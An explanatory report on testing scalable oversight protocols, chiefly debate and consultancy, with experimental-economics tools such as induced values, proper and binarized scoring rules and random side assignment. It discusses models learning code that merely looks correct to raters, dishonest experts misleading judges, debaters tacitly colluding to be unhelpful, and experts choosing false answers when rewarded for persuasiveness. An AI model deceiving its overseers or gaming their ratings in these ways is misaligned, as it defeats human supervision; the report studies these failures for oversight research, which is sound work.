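# Experimental economics methods for testing scalable oversight protocols

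## What is being tested, and why test it on people first?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably check without help. Developers train AI models partly by having people rate their answers, which pushes the models toward answers that earn higher ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading the code whether or how it will run. These judges end up rewarding code that looks right, so the model learns to produce such code whether or not it works.

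An oversight protocol is a fixed set of rules meant to help such a rater. The rules set who speaks, in what order, what the judge sees, and how each party is scored. The judge decides which answer is correct but is less informed than the expert, who may be a human or an AI. This difference in knowledge or skill is called the expertise gap. The gap already exists with an advanced AI system, but an experimenter has to create it, for instance by showing a picture to the expert and hiding it from the judge.

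### Debate and consultancy

Debate is the protocol researchers have discussed most. Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, described it in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Two expert debaters commit to opposing answers to a question. They take turns giving reasons, rebutting each other and pointing out things a judge might miss. The judge reads the transcript and chooses the winner based on who gave the most true, useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and both care only about winning.

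Irving and Askell's toy example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The judge only needs to follow the exchange, without having to think of the passport problem or its solution. Irving and Askell hope that this holds generally, so that the best way to win a debate is to give a true and useful answer.

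A judge with a strong confirmation bias could accept misleading evidence and then refuse the correction, in which case a debater's best strategy is to exploit the bias. Irving and Askell therefore suggest that debate improves judgement when the judge's ability is above some threshold and worsens it when the judge's ability is below. They offer the threshold only as an intuition, and they did not know which side of it people fall on.

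Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one expert, the consultant, argues for a single answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter picks the answer, and it is correct half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right half the time. If judges do better in debate than in consultancy on the same questions, the second expert is probably the reason.

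### A question with two answers

The rest of this report uses the following example. A question has two possible answers, A and B. Exactly one is correct, and each is equally likely beforehand. The expert knows which one is correct, but the judge doesn't and so starts with a 50% probability for A. After hearing the arguments, the judge reports a new probability for A. If A is correct, a report of 80% is an improvement on 50%, while a report of 20% means the arguments moved the judge away from the correct answer.

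In assigned consultancy the mere fact that the consultant argues for A should not move the judge at all, since consultants argue for A just as often when it is false. Only the quality of the argument can carry information. Suppose that consultants assigned to A come up with a case as convincing as this one 60% of the time when A is correct and 20% of the time when it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

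P(A is correct, given this argument) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

If the dishonest consultants improve until they too are this convincing 60% of the time, the formula returns 0.5 and the argument no longer provides any evidence. A judge who hasn't noticed the improvement will keep reporting 75% and will be wrong far more often than that figure implies. A protocol has to ensure that honest arguments are this convincing more often than dishonest ones, by making a true answer easier to defend than a false one. Debate is supposed to do this through rebuttal.

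Rebuttal works only if the judge can check something. Irving and Askell point out that two debaters who have both seen a coin land cannot usefully argue about it before a judge who has not. In their prototype game, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on a blank image. At the end, each debater could reveal one real pixel. The honest player could narrow the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions until a single pixel exposed the lie. Honest players won most of these informal games, but Irving and Askell distrusted the result because a judge could give each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, and a human liar would stumble where a machine might not.

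### How economists describe an experiment

Experimental economists have long studied people who exchange messages under fixed rules with something at stake. Smith's Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002), sets out the standard division of such situations into three elements. The environment is what the participants value, which determines what they can gain from trade. The institution is the language of messages and the rules for exchanging them and turning them into binding contracts. Behaviour is what people choose to send, given the other two. The experimenter sets the environment and the institution and observes the behaviour. *Economics in the Laboratory* (Smith, 2007) explains that experimenters do much of this setting with cash rewards, which give participants the values and costs that the design calls for.

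The history of the field shows why the separation is useful. Bergstrom (2002), in *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science*, recounts how in the 1940s Edward Chamberlin gave Harvard students cards that made each one a buyer or a seller with a private value or cost, then let them walk around the room and haggle. In 39 of 46 sessions they made more trades than the theory of supply and demand predicted, and Chamberlin concluded that the theory failed. Smith later ran a similar market in which traders called out bids and offers publicly, and the market reopened for several "days" with the same values. Prices moved close to the predicted level, even with as few as six to eight traders. Smith had changed both the auction and the repetition, so the comparison does not separate their effects, but it does show that Chamberlin's result depended on his trading rules.

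An oversight protocol divides along the same lines.

| Element | In a market experiment | In an oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Buyers' values and sellers' costs | The question and its correct answer, what each party knows, what each party wants |
| Institution | Rules for bids, offers and contracts | The protocol: turns, time limits, what the judge may see or ask, scoring |
| Behaviour | Bids, offers and trades | Arguments, rebuttals, questions and the judge's reported probability |

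Scoring belongs partly to the institution, which includes the rule that the debater with the judge's vote wins, and partly to the environment, which includes the debater's desire to win. In a laboratory, the experimenter has to create that desire, usually through payment. To compare debate with consultancy, an experimenter keeps the questions, the expertise gap and the stakes constant and changes only the protocol.

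Small changes to the institution can matter a good deal. In one informal trial by Irving and Askell, experts debated a problem in theoretical computer science, and the judge was a layperson who took little part. The judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater didn't notice and so didn't correct. In a second debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side. The debate question had also changed, so the result only suggests that letting judges ask questions helped.

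### A wind tunnel for rules

Economists test new rules in laboratories before anyone relies on them, a practice Bergstrom compares to wind-tunnel testing. For example, in 2007, ten northeastern US states were preparing to sell power companies permits to emit carbon dioxide under an agreement called the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI). According to RGGI's *Auction Design*, a New York state agency acting for the group hired a team led by the University of Virginia and the research institute Resources for the Future, and the team ran mock auctions in a laboratory.

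Two of the candidate formats matter most here. In a sealed-bid, uniform-price auction, everyone bids once, the highest bids win, and all winners pay the highest losing bid. In a clock auction, the price rises in steps, and at each step bidders state how many permits they still want, until demand no longer exceeds supply. In their interim report of May 2007, *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission Allowances*, Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues leaned toward a clock auction with a final sealed round for the first sale of each year's permits. By October, in the final report under the same title, Burtraw and colleagues recommended the sealed-bid format instead. The states adopted it the following March, six months before the first planned sale, according to RGGI's *Design Elements for Regional Allowance Auctions under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (2008).

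*Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2009) reports the experiments, in which 324 students played power companies and earned an average of about $30 each. In a simple setting, the auction formats performed alike. When the team added features of the real market, such as a longer series of auctions, resale, stable costs and the option of saving permits for later, clock auctions raised less money than sealed-bid auctions. Once bidders could also talk in a chat room, clock prices averaged about $2.30, compared with roughly $2.70 for the uniform-price format and a competitive price of $3.60. More than a third of these clock auctions stopped at the minimum price of $2.00. Bidders in a clock auction need to agree only on quantities, while sealed bidders must also coordinate on prices.

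The states did not base their decision on the chat-room results. Holt, Shobe and colleagues (2008) state in *Addendum*, a supplement to the final report, that the team ran those sessions after finishing the report, where the concern about collusion had come from earlier literature. The results are more useful to oversight as an example of a weakness that did not show in a simple setting but appeared once participants had time, repetition and a way to coordinate. A debate protocol that works for an afternoon with novice debaters has been tested in a similarly simple setting.

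Laboratory work is also useful before any data arrive, because running an auction or a debate requires exact rules. Somebody has to decide what happens in a tie, or what the judge sees if a debater runs out of time. Burtraw and colleagues counted this among the benefits of experiments, because working through the details helps planners anticipate problems.

### Why people, and what has changed

In experiments on permit auctions, students stand in for bidders who are also people. Oversight protocols are meant for AI experts, so testing them with human experts is a stranger choice. In 2019 there was little alternative, because debate in ordinary language was well beyond the AI systems of the time. Irving and Askell did not want research on human judges to wait for machine learning to improve, so they proposed using people as both debaters and as the judge. Researchers in human-computer interaction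 already used a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the machine. Irving and Askell's proposal differed in that nobody would hide the substitution.

Their larger argument was that research on oversight needs social scientists. Whether a person can spot a liar, whether training helps, and whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another are questions about human psychology, which social scientists are trained to answer and machine learning researchers are not. The task also gives social scientists unusual freedom. Most social science tries to describe people as they are, but a designer of oversight can train the judges, select the good ones, or conclude that some kinds of question are too hard for them.

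The UK AI Security Institute has since put empirical tests of protocols on its agenda, and it wants researchers to use human participants where language models cannot yet carry a protocol out. One of several open trials it lists would run prover-estimator debate, a newer variant designed to stop debaters from winning with arguments whose flaws are too hard to find. This variant had only theoretical support when the institute wrote. Another trial would repeat earlier work on cross-examination, which is harder to test on people because it relies on snapshots of a debater's earlier state of mind, and nobody can fully restore a person to an earlier state.

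By 2026 the original reason for using people largely no longer applies to the expert's role. AI models can argue either side of a technical question at length, and experimenters have used them as debaters and consultants. People are still needed as judges, because the protocol exists to help a human supervisor and only people can show how well it does so. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, observe that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training and that researchers have studied their cognitive and social properties remarkably little.

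Using people as the experts is still a useful way to check whether the incentives work as designed. When a model defends a false answer badly, the protocol may be the cause, but so may weak prompting or a trained reluctance to deceive. People who are paid for winning have a clear reason to look for loopholes, and any loophole they find is a flaw to fix whether the next experts are people or models. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because many people lie poorly or dislike doing it. Irving and Askell warn that honesty could win in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters even if more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully.

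## How can payment give participants the goals that a protocol assumes?

Debate assumes a judge who wants to find the correct answer and two debaters who want only to win. People who sign up for an experiment may instead want to finish early, look clever, or avoid lying to a stranger. A student assigned to defend answer B has no reason of her own to care whether anyone believes B, and if she doesn't try, the session doesn't test the protocol. Market experiments use cash rewards because students likewise have no reason of their own to want an imaginary commodity.

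### Induced values

Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the theory behind this practice, called induced value theory. It starts from nonsatiation, the assumption that people prefer more money to less. As Smith (1980) states it in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, a person deciding independently between two options that cost nothing to choose and differ only in what they pay always takes the one that pays more.

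Let M(a) be the payment for an action a, and u(M) the value the participant puts on that money. The experimenter cannot observe u, but if u always rises with M, the participant will like the action that earns the most money best. The experimenter can therefore set the payments to make a chosen action best for the participant, without knowing how much the participant cares about money. In a market, the experimenter might promise a buyer $4 for each unit of the commodity she buys, so that she keeps the difference between $4 and the price. Smith compares this to company shares, which nobody would want without their claim to earnings. In a debate, the experimenter can pay the student who defends B for the judge's belief in B.

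Smith developed the conditions further in a 1982 article, *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*. Healy's lecture slides, *Vernon's Precepts*, list three conditions besides nonsatiation that concern payment: saliency, dominance and privacy.

Saliency means that the payment depends on what participants do, in a way they know and understand. A fee for showing up is not salient. A judge's payment has to depend on the probability the judge reports and on which answer is correct, so the experimenter needs questions with known answers. The payment of an expert assigned to mislead has to depend on how strongly the judge believes the false answer, not on hours worked or the number of arguments made.

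Dominance means that the reward outweighs whatever else participants care about. For a judge, the main competing concern is the effort of reading and thinking. For an expert who must mislead, the reward must also outweigh the effort of inventing a plausible story and the discomfort of telling it. Smith's market experiments included a small commission on each trade, 5 cents in one case, to compensate participants for the effort of trading.

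Under privacy, participants see only their own payoffs, which keeps envy, generosity and the wish to come first from affecting their choices. An expert who could see a misled judge lose $3 might try less hard to mislead them. The payment rules can't be private, however, because a judge in a debate should know that both experts gain by being persuasive. An oversight experiment can show everyone the payment formulas and keep each person's earnings private.

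### A score that rewards honest probabilities

A judge's payment can be salient and still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the experimenter pays $10 times the probability that the judge put on the correct answer. A judge who is 80% sure of A and reports 80% earns $8 if A is correct and $2 if it is not, or $6.80 on average. Reporting 100% instead would earn the judge $8 on average. Under this rule, a judge who thinks A is even slightly more likely than not maximizes their expected payment by reporting 100%.

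A proper scoring rule removes this temptation, because reporting one's true probability maximizes the expected score. The logarithmic rule scores the judge by the logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer. If the judge's true probability for A is q and the reported one is r, the expected score is

E(r) = q log₂ r + (1 − q) log₂(1 − r).

As r rises, E(r) changes at a rate proportional to

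q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r).

This is positive when r is below q, negative when r is above q, and zero only when they are equal. The honest report is therefore the single best one. The expected loss from any other report is

q log₂(q/r) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − r)),

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when r = q.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used this rule in experiments where people argued about short stories that the judge could not read. They added a charge for time. The judge decided after each round whether to go on, and received

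S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who reports 50% and stops at once gets −1, and one who puts only 10% on the correct answer gets −3.32. Michael and colleagues included the charge because debaters with unlimited time could end up quoting the whole story, which would close the expertise gap that the experiment was about.

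### What another round is worth

A judge who is 80% sure of A and reports it expects

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72,

before any charge for time. Without the minus sign, this figure is the judge's remaining uncertainty in bits, which runs from 1 bit at 50% to 0 at certainty. Another round costs 0.05, so it pays only if the judge expects it to reduce the uncertainty by more than 0.05 bits, or to open the way to a later round that will.

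Suppose the judge thinks the next round has a two-in-three chance of raising the probability to 90% and will otherwise lower it to 60%. Average uncertainty would fall from 0.72 to 0.64 bits, so the round is worth having. If the round could only move the probability to 85% or 75%, with equal chances, it would reduce average uncertainty by about 0.01 bits, and the judge should stop.

Michael and colleagues chose a charge of 0.05 by reasoning that a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if their confidence rose by only two points. This is correct if the rise is certain, but a judge who knew that the next round would raise their confidence should already be more confident. For a well-calibrated judge, possible rises and falls cancel out on average. At 90%, an even chance of moving to 92% or 88% yields an expected gain of only 0.003 bits, and the probability would have to move almost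 eight points either way for the gain to cover the charge. The charge therefore gives confident judges a stronger reason to stop than the original calculation implies.

Judges often stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after a single round. Michael and colleagues suggest that they had not accounted for the effort of judging another round, which is a problem of dominance. If 0.05 is meant to represent the whole cost of a supervisor's time, the experimenter should either charge less than that or pay a small commission for each round, as Smith did for trades.

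The rule also penalizes small misreports only weakly, though it does discourage false certainty. If the judge who believes 80% reports 85%, the expected score falls by only 0.013 bits. Reporting 90% lowers it by about 0.06 bits, from −0.72 to −0.79, and reporting 99% lowers it by 0.62 bits.

Suppose, for example, that judges start with $10, gain or lose $1.50 per bit, and may report only probabilities from 1% to 99%. The limits are necessary because a report of 0% on the correct answer would score minus infinity. A judge who believes 80% but reports 90% loses only about 10 cents on average, which may be too little to deter someone who enjoys sounding confident.

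### Paying the two debaters

Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the log₂ of the probability that the judge finally assigned to that debater's answer. They did not penalize debaters for time, since a debater who expected to lose might then have made worse arguments to lose faster.

A debater isn't reporting a belief, however, so a logarithmic payment isn't needed to encourage honest reporting. It also changes the game, because Irving and Askell's debaters have exactly opposed interests and debaters paid logarithmically don't, as the figures below show. The linear payment in the right-hand columns gives each debater $10 times the judge's probability for their side.

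| Judge's final probability for A | A's debater, log₂ | B's debater, log₂ | Sum | A's debater, linear | B's debater, linear | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −2.64 | $8 | $2 | $10 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −3.47 | $9 | $1 | $10 |

With logarithmic payment, the debaters' total score is highest when the judge stays at 50%, having learned nothing. In a single debate this may not matter, because the honest debater still prefers a convinced judge. But suppose two debaters meet repeatedly and take turns defending the correct answer. If judges always end at 90% for the truth, each debater averages −1.74. If both debaters argue vaguely and judges always end at 50%, each averages −1, so both would gain from a tacit agreement to be unhelpful.

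The debaters can only find such an agreement if each knows how the other is paid. Smith (2002) makes this point about two-person games in *Method in Experiment*: players who don't know each other's payoffs cannot deliberately coordinate on an outcome that suits both. Since the rules of a debate should be public, it is safer to choose payments that leave no joint gain to find. The linear payment does this because the two debaters' payments always add up to the same amount. Subtracting $5 from each debater's payment makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives.

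Logarithmic payment also makes debaters cautious. Suppose a dishonest debater can either say little, which leaves the judge's probability for the debater's side at 50%, or tell a bold lie. The lie has a 60% chance of raising that probability to 90% and a 40% chance of being exposed by the opponent, which lowers it to 1%. Under the linear payment, the lie is worth $5.44 on average, against $5 for saying little. Under the logarithmic payment, it is worth −2.75 on average, against −1, so the debater says little. An experiment meant to test whether bold lies work should not penalize debaters so heavily for trying them.

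### Leaderboards instead of cash

Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour, regardless of their scores. They asked participants to maximize their average score in each role and ranked them on separate leaderboards for judges, debaters arguing for the correct answer and debaters arguing for the wrong one.

The hourly wage is not salient because, like a show-up fee, it gives people a reason to attend but no reason to be accurate. The leaderboard is salient because rank depends on the score, but nobody knows how much participants valued their rank or whether that outweighed the effort. It also reintroduces the desire to come first, which privacy is meant to prevent.

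A proper scoring rule stops being proper when the prize goes to the top score, because judges can improve their chance of winning by exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a judge competes on a single debate against a rival who has scored −0.15. If the judge thinks A is 80% likely to be correct and reports 80%, the best possible score is −0.32, which loses. Reporting 95% scores −0.07 if A is correct, so the judge has an 80% chance of winning by their own estimate. This incentive weakens as luck averages out over more debates, but the study's 19 participants shared 413 sessions, or about 22 each if split equally. Judges in the study were overconfident when they reported more than 90%. This is consistent with the tournament explanation but does not establish it, because people are often overconfident even when they aren't being ranked.

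Leaderboards can reasonably be defended. Smith accepted that participants may enjoy winning for its own sake, and thought this harmless as long as a better result always brought more enjoyment, because the enjoyment then motivates them in the same direction as money. Most of the participants were university debaters, who presumably like to win arguments, and the judges were right in 84% of the human debates, so they were clearly trying. But Smith warned that results from asking people to act as if profits were real depend more on who the participants are, who runs the session and how complex the task is. A leaderboard that motivates university debaters may therefore not motivate people recruited online.

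The scores leave some doubt about how hard judges were trying to maximize them. The average was −0.89 in human debates, −1.24 in human consultancies, and below −1 in both formats with AI experts. In the three settings with averages below −1, judges would have done better on average to report 50% and leave. They may not have realized this, or they may have cared more about finding the answer than about the score.

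### Risk aversion and the binarized scoring rule

Replacing the leaderboard with cash creates a different problem, because participants may not maximize their average payment. Nonsatiation guarantees only that people choose the larger of two certain sums, and a judge's score is always uncertain.

Under the cash scheme above, with $10 to start and $1.50 per bit, a judge who believes A at 80% and reports it ends up with $9.52 if A is correct and $6.52 if not. Reporting 70% changes these to $9.23 and $7.39. This lowers the judge's average payment by less than 6 cents but shrinks the gap between the good and bad outcomes from $3.00 to $1.83, so a risk-averse judge may well report 70%. An experimenter who recorded only which answer the judge favours would not notice the change, but any measure based on the probabilities would make the judge look less convinced than they were.

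*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) addresses this problem by making the judge's report determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. In a common version, a judge who reports probability r that A is correct wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if A is correct and 1 − r² if it is not. For a judge who believes A has probability q of being correct, the overall chance of winning is highest at r = q, and any other report lowers it by (q − r)². Because the only outcomes are prize or no prize, hedging can't make the payoff safer, and anyone who prefers the prize wants the highest chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk.

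The same method would work for debaters. The experimenter could hold a single draw for $20, which A's debater wins with a chance equal to the judge's final probability for A, and B's debater wins otherwise. Exactly one of them wins, so their interests are fully opposed, and neither gains by avoiding risk.

### When explaining the incentives makes reports worse

In theory, the binarized rule gives anyone who can combine the two chances correctly a reason to report honestly. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested it on a question where they knew what an honest report would be. They told University of Pittsburgh students the chance that the selected urn was red, for example eight in ten, then asked them to report that chance, with an $8 prize at stake.

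One group of students got a full explanation, and their screens showed the chance of winning under each colour as they moved a slider. They gave false reports 41.5% of the time. Another group, told only that honest reports would maximize their chance of winning, gave false reports 21.7% of the time. The difference came from cases where the true chance was not 50%. In those cases the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and more than half of the fully informed group's false reports lay between the true chance and 50%. In another treatment, students discovered the payoffs gradually through feedback. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, so confusion about the task is an unlikely explanation.

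Students are drawn to reports closer to 50% because of the numbers they see on the screen. A student who knows the chance of red is 80% but reports 70% lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. The screen shows the chance of winning rising from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue and falling from 96% to 91% if it is red, but it doesn't show the overall chance. When Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator for the overall chance, the share of false reports fell to 32.5%, and false reports no longer leaned toward 50%.

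In oversight experiments, a pull toward the middle could hide a real difference between protocols. If debate leaves judges 85% confident and consultancy leaves them 60% confident, the debate judges' reports have more room to shrink. Michael and colleagues also showed their judges a bar graph of the score they would get under each answer, to help them calibrate. This kind of display caused trouble in Pittsburgh, but these judges were overconfident at the top of the scale, so any pull toward the middle was too weak to prevent that.

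Other economists doubt that the problem is so general. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the lean toward 50%, but new experiments turned out differently. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel had students answer alone and in pairs, and read the pairs' chat messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. They found few. When the true chance was 60%, 96.6% of individuals reported it correctly under the binarized rule with full details, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no details. On hard questions people made many errors, but mostly because they were confused. Healy and Kagel, whose participants typed in a number, suspect that the clickable slider and constantly changing payoff figures contributed to the Pittsburgh result.

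Healy and Kagel recommend using a price list but explaining it in the instructions instead of showing it on the decision screen. For a debate judge, each row of the list would offer a choice between $10 if A is correct and $10 with some stated chance, which rises from 0% to 100% down the list. A judge who is 80% sure of A should prefer the first option up to the row that offers 80% and the second after that. The row where the judge switches gives the judge's reported probability that A is correct. The computer then picks one row at random and pays according to the judge's choice in that row. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy advises letting people type the probability and showing the list only in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window.

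The price list is easier for participants to reason about, because they only have to choose the better option in each row. But it penalizes small errors half as much as the binarized rule does. Someone who believes 80% but reports 90% lowers their chance of winning by half a percentage point, an expected loss of 5 cents on a $10 prize.

Simply asking judges recruited online for their beliefs may work just as well. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a research centre's summary of work by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, neither the binarized rule nor a related bidding method made online participants' reports more accurate than an unpaid request did. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors, and participants found both methods harder and slower. These results concern the last step, turning a belief into a number. Judges may still need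 payment to read a long debate carefully, which is much more work.

### Reluctant liars

Healy and Kagel also tested a rule that rewards exaggeration, a lottery version of the linear payment under which a judge who leans toward A does best by reporting 100%. Most people told the truth anyway. When the true chance was 60%, 89.8% of individuals and every pair reported 60%. One participant had evidently worked out that 100% paid best but still agreed with a partner to report 30%. Healy and Kagel interpret these results as an apparent aversion to lying, which is encouraging for anyone who has to pay a judge.

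Paying participants to win may not make them act like the theory's dishonest expert, who cares only about winning and lies whenever it pays. The classic demonstration is Gneezy's 2005 article *Deception: The Role of Consequences*. In its experiment, one person knew which of two options paid the other more and sent a message recommending one of them. People lied more readily when they had more to gain, and less readily when the lie would cost the other person more. Fewer were willing to lie for extra money than to take the same amount from the other person by choosing the option themselves.

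Suppose an expert in a debate earns $10 times the probability the judge assigns to the false answer, and one more false claim would raise that probability by 15 percentage points, earning the expert another $1.50. An expert who would pay $2 to avoid making the claim will leave it out, and the judge will find the correct answer more easily. The experimenter may then attribute this success to the protocol when it came from the expert's reluctance to lie. Such reluctance makes both debate and consultancy look safer than they are. The effect is probably larger for consultancy, where no one rebuts the expert's lies, in which case the measured advantage of debate would be too small.

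The size of the problem depends on the participants and the format. Competitive debaters regularly defend positions they don't hold, and everyone in an assigned debate knows that one side must be wrong, so arguing for a false answer is more like bluffing in poker than betraying someone. Free text also lets an expert mislead by quoting selectively, without stating anything false. *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, which compared people who could only pick a number with people who could also write freely, notes that aversion to lying may depend on how messages are collected. Still, Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have given up too easily.

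Smith observes that every experiment assumes, among other things, that the payoffs are adequate, and that researchers usually examine such assumptions when a result contradicts the theory. A result that favours debate needs the same scrutiny, because dishonest experts with too little reason to lie would also produce one. The experimenter can check by raising the stakes. At $20 instead of $10, the false claim above is worth $3, and the expert who would have paid $2 to avoid making it now makes it. If dishonest experts become more persuasive when the payment doubles, the original payment was too low to give them the goal that the protocol assumes. If nothing changes, they were either already trying their hardest or unwilling to lie for either amount. Questioning participants afterwards can help to distinguish these two explanations. Michael and colleagues had debaters rate how accurately each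 side had represented the story and how well it had used the available evidence. A dishonest debater whose account was scrupulously accurate was probably holding back.

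## Who should play the judge, the honest expert and the dishonest expert?

Payment gives a participant a reason to defend a false answer, but if participants choose who does so, their choices affect the result. If confident speakers volunteer to lie and shy ones prefer to tell the truth, judges will believe many false answers, and debate will look worse than it would with evenly matched debaters. If only weak speakers agree to lie, debate will look better.

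### Drawing lots for sides

Experimenters usually deal with differences in debating skill by assigning both roles and sides at random. Random assignment makes skill unrelated to honesty, so the differences average out over many sessions, even though one debater may still be better than the other in any one session. Michael and colleagues assigned answers to their debaters at random.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran each pairing of AI debaters twice, with the sides swapped, and averaged the results because some answers are easier to defend than others. If a model wins 70% of its debates with one set of answers and 50% with the opposite set, its win rate is 60%. People can't repeat a debate as cleanly, because a debater who has just argued for A remembers the case against B.

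The arguments must also be the judge's only clue to which expert is honest. Dishonest debaters in the experiments by Michael and colleagues often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither speech until both were finished. Khan and colleagues advise giving both AI debaters the same instructions, partly because a model told that its answer is wrong tends to concede. A concession gives the judge the correct answer without providing evidence about the protocol.

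Experimenters can also bias a comparison by picking able people for one protocol and not the other. Judges vary widely in ability. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the two best together judged 36 human debates and got every one right. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, which is reasonable if real supervisors will also be trained and selected. They selected on agreement with other judges and the quality of written explanations, neither of which requires the correct answers. The results then apply to judges of that standard rather than to people in general.

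### Wrong half the time

Assigned consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, so the judge starts with a 50% probability that the consultant is right, as in debate. Without this rule, a consultant might be right 90% of the time, and a judge who ignored the arguments and always agreed would be right just as often. The judge would also have less to learn, since a 90% starting probability leaves only 0.47 bits of uncertainty instead of 1.

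The rule also produces enough lies to study. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that it gives an experiment equal statistical power for cases where the expert is right and cases where the expert is wrong. In 200 consultancies, an assigned consultant defends about 100 false answers, while an adviser who is right 90% of the time defends about 20. If judges catch 60% of the false answers, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with the assigned consultant and 11 with the adviser.

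A drawback of assigned consultancy is that the consultant is dishonest half the time. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time with an honest consultant, 60% with a dishonest one, and 80% in debate. Assigned consultancy then scores 75%, which is worse than debate. If the consultant were honest 90% of the time and judges responded to the arguments as before, consultancy would score 87%, which is better than debate. In practice, judges would probably trust the more honest consultant more, and so catch fewer of the remaining lies.

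Michael and colleagues intended the rule as a worst case of training on human ratings. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. This ordinary case is milder because nobody has told the model to defend a false answer half the time.

### Letting the expert choose

The main alternative is open consultancy, in which the expert picks the answer. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed it as a tougher baseline to compare debate against. A developer trains the expert to choose a side and justify it, rewarding it according to how strongly the judge believes that side. After training, the user accepts whichever answer the expert chooses.

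Let c₁ be how convincing the expert can make the true answer, and c₂ how convincing the expert can make the false one. An expert who cares only about the reward will choose the true answer when c₁ is greater than c₂, and the false answer when c₂ is greater. In the second case, the user will be wrong every time.

Roger also describes a case in which open consultancy beats debate, where true arguments are slightly more convincing on average but individual arguments vary a lot. For example, if convincingness has a mean of 0.1 for true arguments and −0.1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, the true argument is more convincing in only 56% of debates. In open consultancy, an expert trained on many such questions learns which side does better on average and always picks the true side.

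This calculation assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing each one is, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic. Debate is supposed to work by changing how convincing the arguments are. One commenter on the post objected that a non-expert might be convinced by a lone consultant arguing that √3 is rational, or by one arguing that it is irrational, whereas a debate would force the judge to compare the two proofs. A second commenter, who had worked on the debate experiments, replied that debaters trained to win would also choose their answers, so the fair comparison is with open debate.

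Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two open forms using AI judges and AI experts, without training the experts. They reused the assigned sessions in which the expert had defended the answer it gave when asked directly, instead of running new ones. That answer was correct for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

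In their data, judges also did worse against false answers that the consultant would have chosen than against assigned false answers. The arguments came from the same sessions, so the likely reason, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, is that the model chose wrongly on harder questions. Comparing self-chosen lies with self-chosen truths would therefore mean comparing harder questions with easier ones.

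One solution is to record each expert's own answer and then assign sides by lot. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the first of these steps with AI experts, collecting their independent answers before any discussion. With human experts, the experimenter could take both steps and then compare, on the same questions, those who argued for their own answer with those assigned a different one.

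Open designs also need a measure of success other than accuracy, because a judge who accepts every answer will look accurate when the proposer is usually right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let one model propose a solution and a second agree or disagree with it, because forcing models to argue for false answers would weaken consultancy. They measured judges by macro-F1, which scores the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" separately and averages the two. Each score falls if the judge gives that verdict wrongly or fails to give it when it applies. A judge who accepts every answer from a proposer who is right 90% of the time gets 0.95 for "correct", 0 for "incorrect", and 0.47 overall.

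### Does the protocol reward the truth?

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects to evaluating protocols by accuracy. It describes an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the expert chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models usually choose the truth, OpenTrust would beat most protocols on accuracy, but it involves no oversight, and the judge would believe an expert who began to lie just as readily.

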